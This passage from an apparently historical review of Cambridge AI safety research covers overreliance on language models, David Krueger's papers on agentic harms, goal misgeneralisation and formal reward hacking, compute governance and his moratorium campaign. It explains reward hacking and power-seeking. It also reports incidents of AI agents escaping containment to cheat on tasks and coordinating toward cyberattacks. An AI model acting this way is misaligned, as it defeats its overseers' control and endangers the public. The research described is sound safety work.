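Language models have made the problem of loafing more pressing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025, since revised) argued that reducing overreliance should become a central aim of research on these models. Bhatt, the last of the paper's 17 authors, had co-written the 2022 prediction that aversion would be the bigger long-term problem. The later paper reverses that emphasis but doesn't flatly contradict the earlier one, since it concerns a technology that few people were using in early 2022 and accepts that people can also rely on AI too little.

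The authors define overreliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer, and trust as a feeling. They cite an American case in which lawyers filed a brief with six citations that a language model had invented. A lawyer in a hurry may use a citation that she doesn't entirely trust. If so, making people's trust more accurate will not by itself stop them from relying on bad advice. This is a problem for any programme that treats transparency mainly as a means to trust.

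To see how common such cases are, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models examine 1,339 AI incidents reported from 2015 to 2025 and counted those that all three classed as overreliance. One of the researchers checked the models' ratings. The number of these incidents rose as AI spread, but their share of all incidents held steady over the decade. This suggests that overreliance has grown with the use of AI, and is weaker evidence that people have become more careless. Reported incidents are also a poor guide to mistakes that nobody notices.

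The remedies from the earlier work don't transfer easily to language models. CLUE needs a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, which researchers still struggle to get from language models because they can state made-up claims as fluently as facts. A confident tone, a neat structure and a list of citations can make an answer look checked. The authors therefore list explanations among the features of a system that affect overreliance. They describe varying the explanation with the model's confidence, so that the user sees the case for other answers when confidence is low. They also suggest adding friction, such as an extra step before a user can accept an answer.

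As recently as November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* described the evidence as mixed: explanations sometimes help people use AI advice efficiently, but some types may increase overreliance. Its experiment was on fact-checking, where people can at least compare the advice with the evidence.

CFI's connection with the overreliance paper is thin. Weller is not an author, and the paper gives Bhatt's affiliation only as the University of Cambridge. Bhatt kept a tie to the centre after his doctorate. Slides from his time in New York, for a talk also titled *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, list him as a CFI associate fellow, but the fellowship does not show that CFI supported the paper. On his website, Bhatt says he will soon announce a Trustworthy AI Laboratory at Cambridge.

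## David Krueger and joint work on catastrophic risk, 2020 to 2026

David Krueger, an assistant professor in the Department of Engineering from 2021 to 2024, studied faults in AI systems, which he thinks could lead to human extinction. He belonged to the CBL, the lab that contains the MLG, and led a research group there on deep learning and AI safety. In 2023 he was also a research director at the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute.

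CSER listed Krueger as a research affiliate in its profile of him. The University of Cambridge's November 2023 interview, *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?*, gives him this title and his other Cambridge title. The affiliation is therefore well documented, but neither source gives a starting date or mentions any duties or money.

Krueger is not known to have held a post at CFI. The interview, the CSER profile and his later biographies in Canada don't mention one. His known links with CFI are papers he wrote with people who worked there.

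### What makes a system agentic

CSER's profile lists only one paper by Krueger, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), written with Chan, Salganik and others. Fourteen of its 22 authors gave a Cambridge affiliation. Krueger, Weller and Bhatt belonged to the MLG, John Burden worked at CSER, and the other ten named only the university. Nobody gave CFI as an affiliation, although Weller thanked the Leverhulme Trust for support "via CFI" and Bhatt had his CFI scholarship.

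Krueger was one of three authors who did most to set the project's direction. The paper doesn't credit Burden, Weller or Bhatt with a major part in the direction or the writing, so the group and the two centres probably worked together less closely than the author list suggests.

Chan and colleagues treated agency as a matter of degree and did not try to draw a line between agents and other programs. They named four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination. One of their examples was a program that compiles a literature review.

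| Characteristic | The degree to which a system | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | achieves a goal without instructions on how to do it | The user names the topic but not the steps |
| Directness of impact | affects the world without a human in between | The program searches and reads without asking for approval |
| Goal-directedness | acts as if its purpose were to achieve a measurable objective | It tries to find as many relevant papers as it can |
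| Long-term planning | makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead | What it reads first affects what it looks for next |

An ordinary search engine has much less agency, because the user must type each query, choose the papers and write the review. The authors also distinguished agency from autonomy. They did not count a factory robot as an agent, even if it can run for a long time without an operator, because it affects only the product it is making.

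They expected systems to become more agentic for several reasons. Such systems need less human labour and may find solutions that people would miss. Armies may fear falling behind their rivals, researchers want the prestige, and little regulation restricted such systems in 2023. Agency might also emerge as an unplanned by-product of general improvements.

### The harms the paper foresaw

Some of the harms are slow and spread across society. A system that recommends videos, for example, may learn that it can keep people watching by changing what they want. No single recommendation does much damage, so nobody may notice the change until it has affected millions of people. Major platforms were already choosing what their users saw with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible.

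Another danger is that people lose the power to govern themselves collectively. Companies and governments might each hand over a few more decisions to AI, with none of them judging the risk large enough to stop. Alternatively, power might concentrate in a "coding elite" of software developers, executives and investors. Both could happen together if a few firms gained power over everyone else while losing control of their own systems.

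The authors also expected harms that nobody had yet identified. A system might exploit a flaw in its reward, or seek money and influence because these help with almost any goal. The authors cited an experiment in which further training made a language model more likely to express such aims, but warned that expressing an aim is different from acting on it.

Most of this was argument by analogy and extrapolation, and the authors did not claim that much more agentic systems were coming soon. Events have since strengthened their case. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had taught Krueger at Montreal, wrote *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* in September 2026. It described recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and had coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

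As a remedy, Chan and colleagues suggested that society might set a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of sectors such as energy, health care and the military. This would require a way to measure agency, which they left to future work.

### Does calling a system an agent excuse its makers?

Chan and colleagues held that agency and responsibility are separate, and that an AI system's agency does not reduce people's moral responsibility. Similarly, an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee chose what to do. Some scholars call AI agency a myth that hides the people responsible for a system. If a bank's "agent" refuses a loan unfairly, the bank may find it easier to blame the software. Chan and colleagues shared this concern but did not agree that AI agency is a myth. They added that people who think software cannot have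 agency will not notice when they are giving up their own agency.

The comparison with employment answers the objection in principle, and may even understate the makers' responsibility, since a program, unlike an employee, can't share the blame. But the critics also worry about how people will use the word in practice, and a careful definition in an academic paper won't stop a company from misusing it. The paper cites a survey in which people tended to hold developers responsible, which is reassuring, although the survey asked about fictional robots.

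### When a system learns the wrong goal

Two technical papers gave these worries firmer support. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which matched what the researchers wanted. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. It had apparently learned to go right. Goal misgeneralisation means that a program keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. It resembles the fault in the program that used snow to recognise wolves, but a program that acts can do more damage than one that only labels pictures.

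Krueger joined the project after its first public version, so he did not originate the idea, but he proposed the formal definition. It compares two explanations of a program's behaviour in new conditions. One treats the program as an agent pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device following fixed rules. If the agent explanation fits better and the program still earns little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid world, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a program that had memorised a route and got lost. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

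Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This is an easy fix when designers know which coincidence to remove, but often they will not. In another test, a program trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its training had not specified whether colour or shape mattered. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a more general approach, which trains the program on the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. Programs trained this way were more robust, though the training did not always find the ideal solution.

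### Why a small error in the reward can matter

In CoinRun the reward was right and the program scored badly. Reward hacking is the reverse, in which a program scores well on a flawed reward. A well-known example is a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting bonuses and never finished the course. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues, including Krueger, gave the first formal definition. Suppose J₁ is the average reward that a policy, or way of behaving, earns under the designer's proxy, and J₂ is what it earns under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

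J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a switch from π to π′ improves the score and makes the real result worse.

In their example, a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner of a cleaning robot, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 2, but the robot earns 1 for each room it cleans. If the robot always follows a fixed plan, this simplification is safe, because a plan that earns the robot more is never worth less to the owner. If the kitchen is worth 3, the simplification is no longer safe, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic and bedroom than for cleaning only the kitchen, although the owner would rather have the kitchen clean.

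Even the safe version fails if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the kitchen nine times out of ten, and nothing otherwise, averages a proxy reward of 0.9 but a true reward of 1.8. Skalse and colleagues proved that once every randomised policy is available, any proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Randomising lets the agent adjust those frequencies slightly, and if the two sets of weights rank policies differently, some adjustment will raise one sum and lower the other.

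In the Cambridge interview, Krueger said this showed that arbitrarily small errors in a reward "could make optimizing it unsafe". The result is weaker than that may sound, because it concerns the direction of the change and not its size. If the kitchen were worth 1.01 and the attic 1, a robot that earned 1 for either would have a hackable reward, but choosing the attic would reduce the true reward by only 0.01. The authors conceded that their definition was arguably too strict. It counts policies that a system would almost never find in training, and a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. They also proved that if the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently but does not rate them all equally. They advised limiting the available policies or the amount of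 optimisation, and checking a system before deploying it.

Later researchers have kept the definition but noted its limits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but "particularly strict". *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include programs that exploit bugs in their environment even when the reward is reasonable.

Krueger listed only the University of Cambridge as his affiliation on both technical papers, and no co-author listed CSER. The papers deal with dangers that concern the centre, but they are not evidence that it took part in the research.

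### Checking what developers claim

The policy papers are better evidence of joint work, though mostly by Weller. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, has 59 authors, including Krueger and Weller. Two of its five lead authors, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, gave both CSER and CFI as affiliations, as did Ó hÉigeartaigh. But Krueger was still in Montreal, so only Weller connects the report to the MLG. Authors are listed roughly in order of contribution, with Krueger 34th and Weller 46th. Some took part only through a workshop or discussions, and most did not necessarily endorse the whole report. Gretchen Krueger of OpenAI, one of the lead authors, is a different person from David Krueger.

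Brundage and colleagues argued that ethical principles were of little use if outsiders could not tell whether companies followed them. They wanted AI to have something like the laws, standards and institutions that lead people to trust aircraft. Their ten recommendations included independent audits, rewards for people who find safety flaws, and shared reports of accidents. They also wanted records detailed enough to trace the cause of a failure, more research on interpreting AI systems, and public money for academics' computing power. With audits, a loan applicant would no longer have to take the bank's word that its model had been checked. Krueger similarly complained in 2023 that developers mostly "mark their own homework".

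### Regulating computing power

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim, Weller and 16 others, examines how to oversee AI developers through the computing power they use. Belfield, a primary author, gave CFI as his affiliation, and Avin, another author, gave CSER. Weller was listed 17th in an approximate order of contribution, and Krueger was not an author. CFI includes the paper among Weller's work.

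Chips are easier to regulate than data sets or algorithms, which anyone who obtains them can copy at almost no cost and which a regulator can't easily take back. Training a leading model requires thousands of chips in large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them, and regulators can count them and measure their performance. The supply chain is also so concentrated that a government could start monitoring the trade with a handful of firms. In 2024 TSMC made most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data centre chips.

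Regulators could use this control in three ways. They could learn who is building powerful systems, by keeping a register of chips or requiring cloud companies to report very large jobs. They could influence what people build, by giving academics or safety researchers more compute. And they could enforce rules, for instance by denying compute to a developer whose system had failed an audit. The more drastic ideas include chips that a regulator can disable remotely and training runs that cannot start until several parties approve, as with some nuclear weapons. The authors disagreed about which of these measures were desirable.

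They warned that monitoring could expose private information and trade secrets, and that a government with power over compute could use it to suppress dissent or protect favoured companies. A remote off switch would also give hackers a target. They therefore wanted to exempt small-scale computing and reserve the strictest controls for the gravest risks.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a specialised model, such as one for biology, may need little of it. Algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, so reaching a given level of ability takes less money and hardware each year. The most advanced models will still need enormous data centres as long as larger training runs keep producing better results. Controls on compute can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, giving society time to prepare, but probably can't prevent it for good.

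### Krueger's call for a moratorium

While at Cambridge, Krueger wrote in a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* that technical work might be important but was "unlikely to play a decisive" role, because the challenge was global coordination. In 2023 he initiated a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the Center for AI Safety published. He moved to the University of Montreal in 2024 and became a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute.

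In 2025 Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build AI more capable than people. He called it "a bold bet that society will reject AI" in *AI is not inevitable*. The nonprofit said in its funding proposal, on Manifund's *Evitable* page, that it aimed to make the American midterm elections a "referendum" on whether to continue developing frontier AI, the most capable systems. In *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, Krueger (2026) argued that other efforts to make society resilient are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

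In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk supported him. Krueger welcomed the call but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that the plans did not go far or fast enough. He wanted an "immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

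If more powerful AI is likely to be fatal, a slowdown only postpones the disaster unless researchers use the time to make it safe. Krueger's support for a moratorium is consistent with that reasoning, but a moratorium would be much harder to achieve than a slowdown. Governments would have to check that nobody was training a forbidden model in secret. Controls on compute are an obvious tool, but because of the limits that Sastry and colleagues described, an indefinite ban would become harder to enforce every year unless it also slowed progress in algorithms and chips. Chan and colleagues argued in 2023 that people could campaign for a ban and still work on reducing harm in case the campaign failed. Krueger now does both, since he has kept his research post.

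Krueger's affiliation with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) outlasted his job at Cambridge. CSER still listed him as a research affiliate in January 2025, and Mila's *David Scott Krueger* still mentioned the centre in late November 2026. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that gave him a chair in 2025, doesn't mention the centre in its profile, *David Krueger*. CSER's own profile is out of date, because it describes him as an assistant professor at Cambridge. He is probably still an affiliate in name, but none of these biographies describes any current work for the centre.
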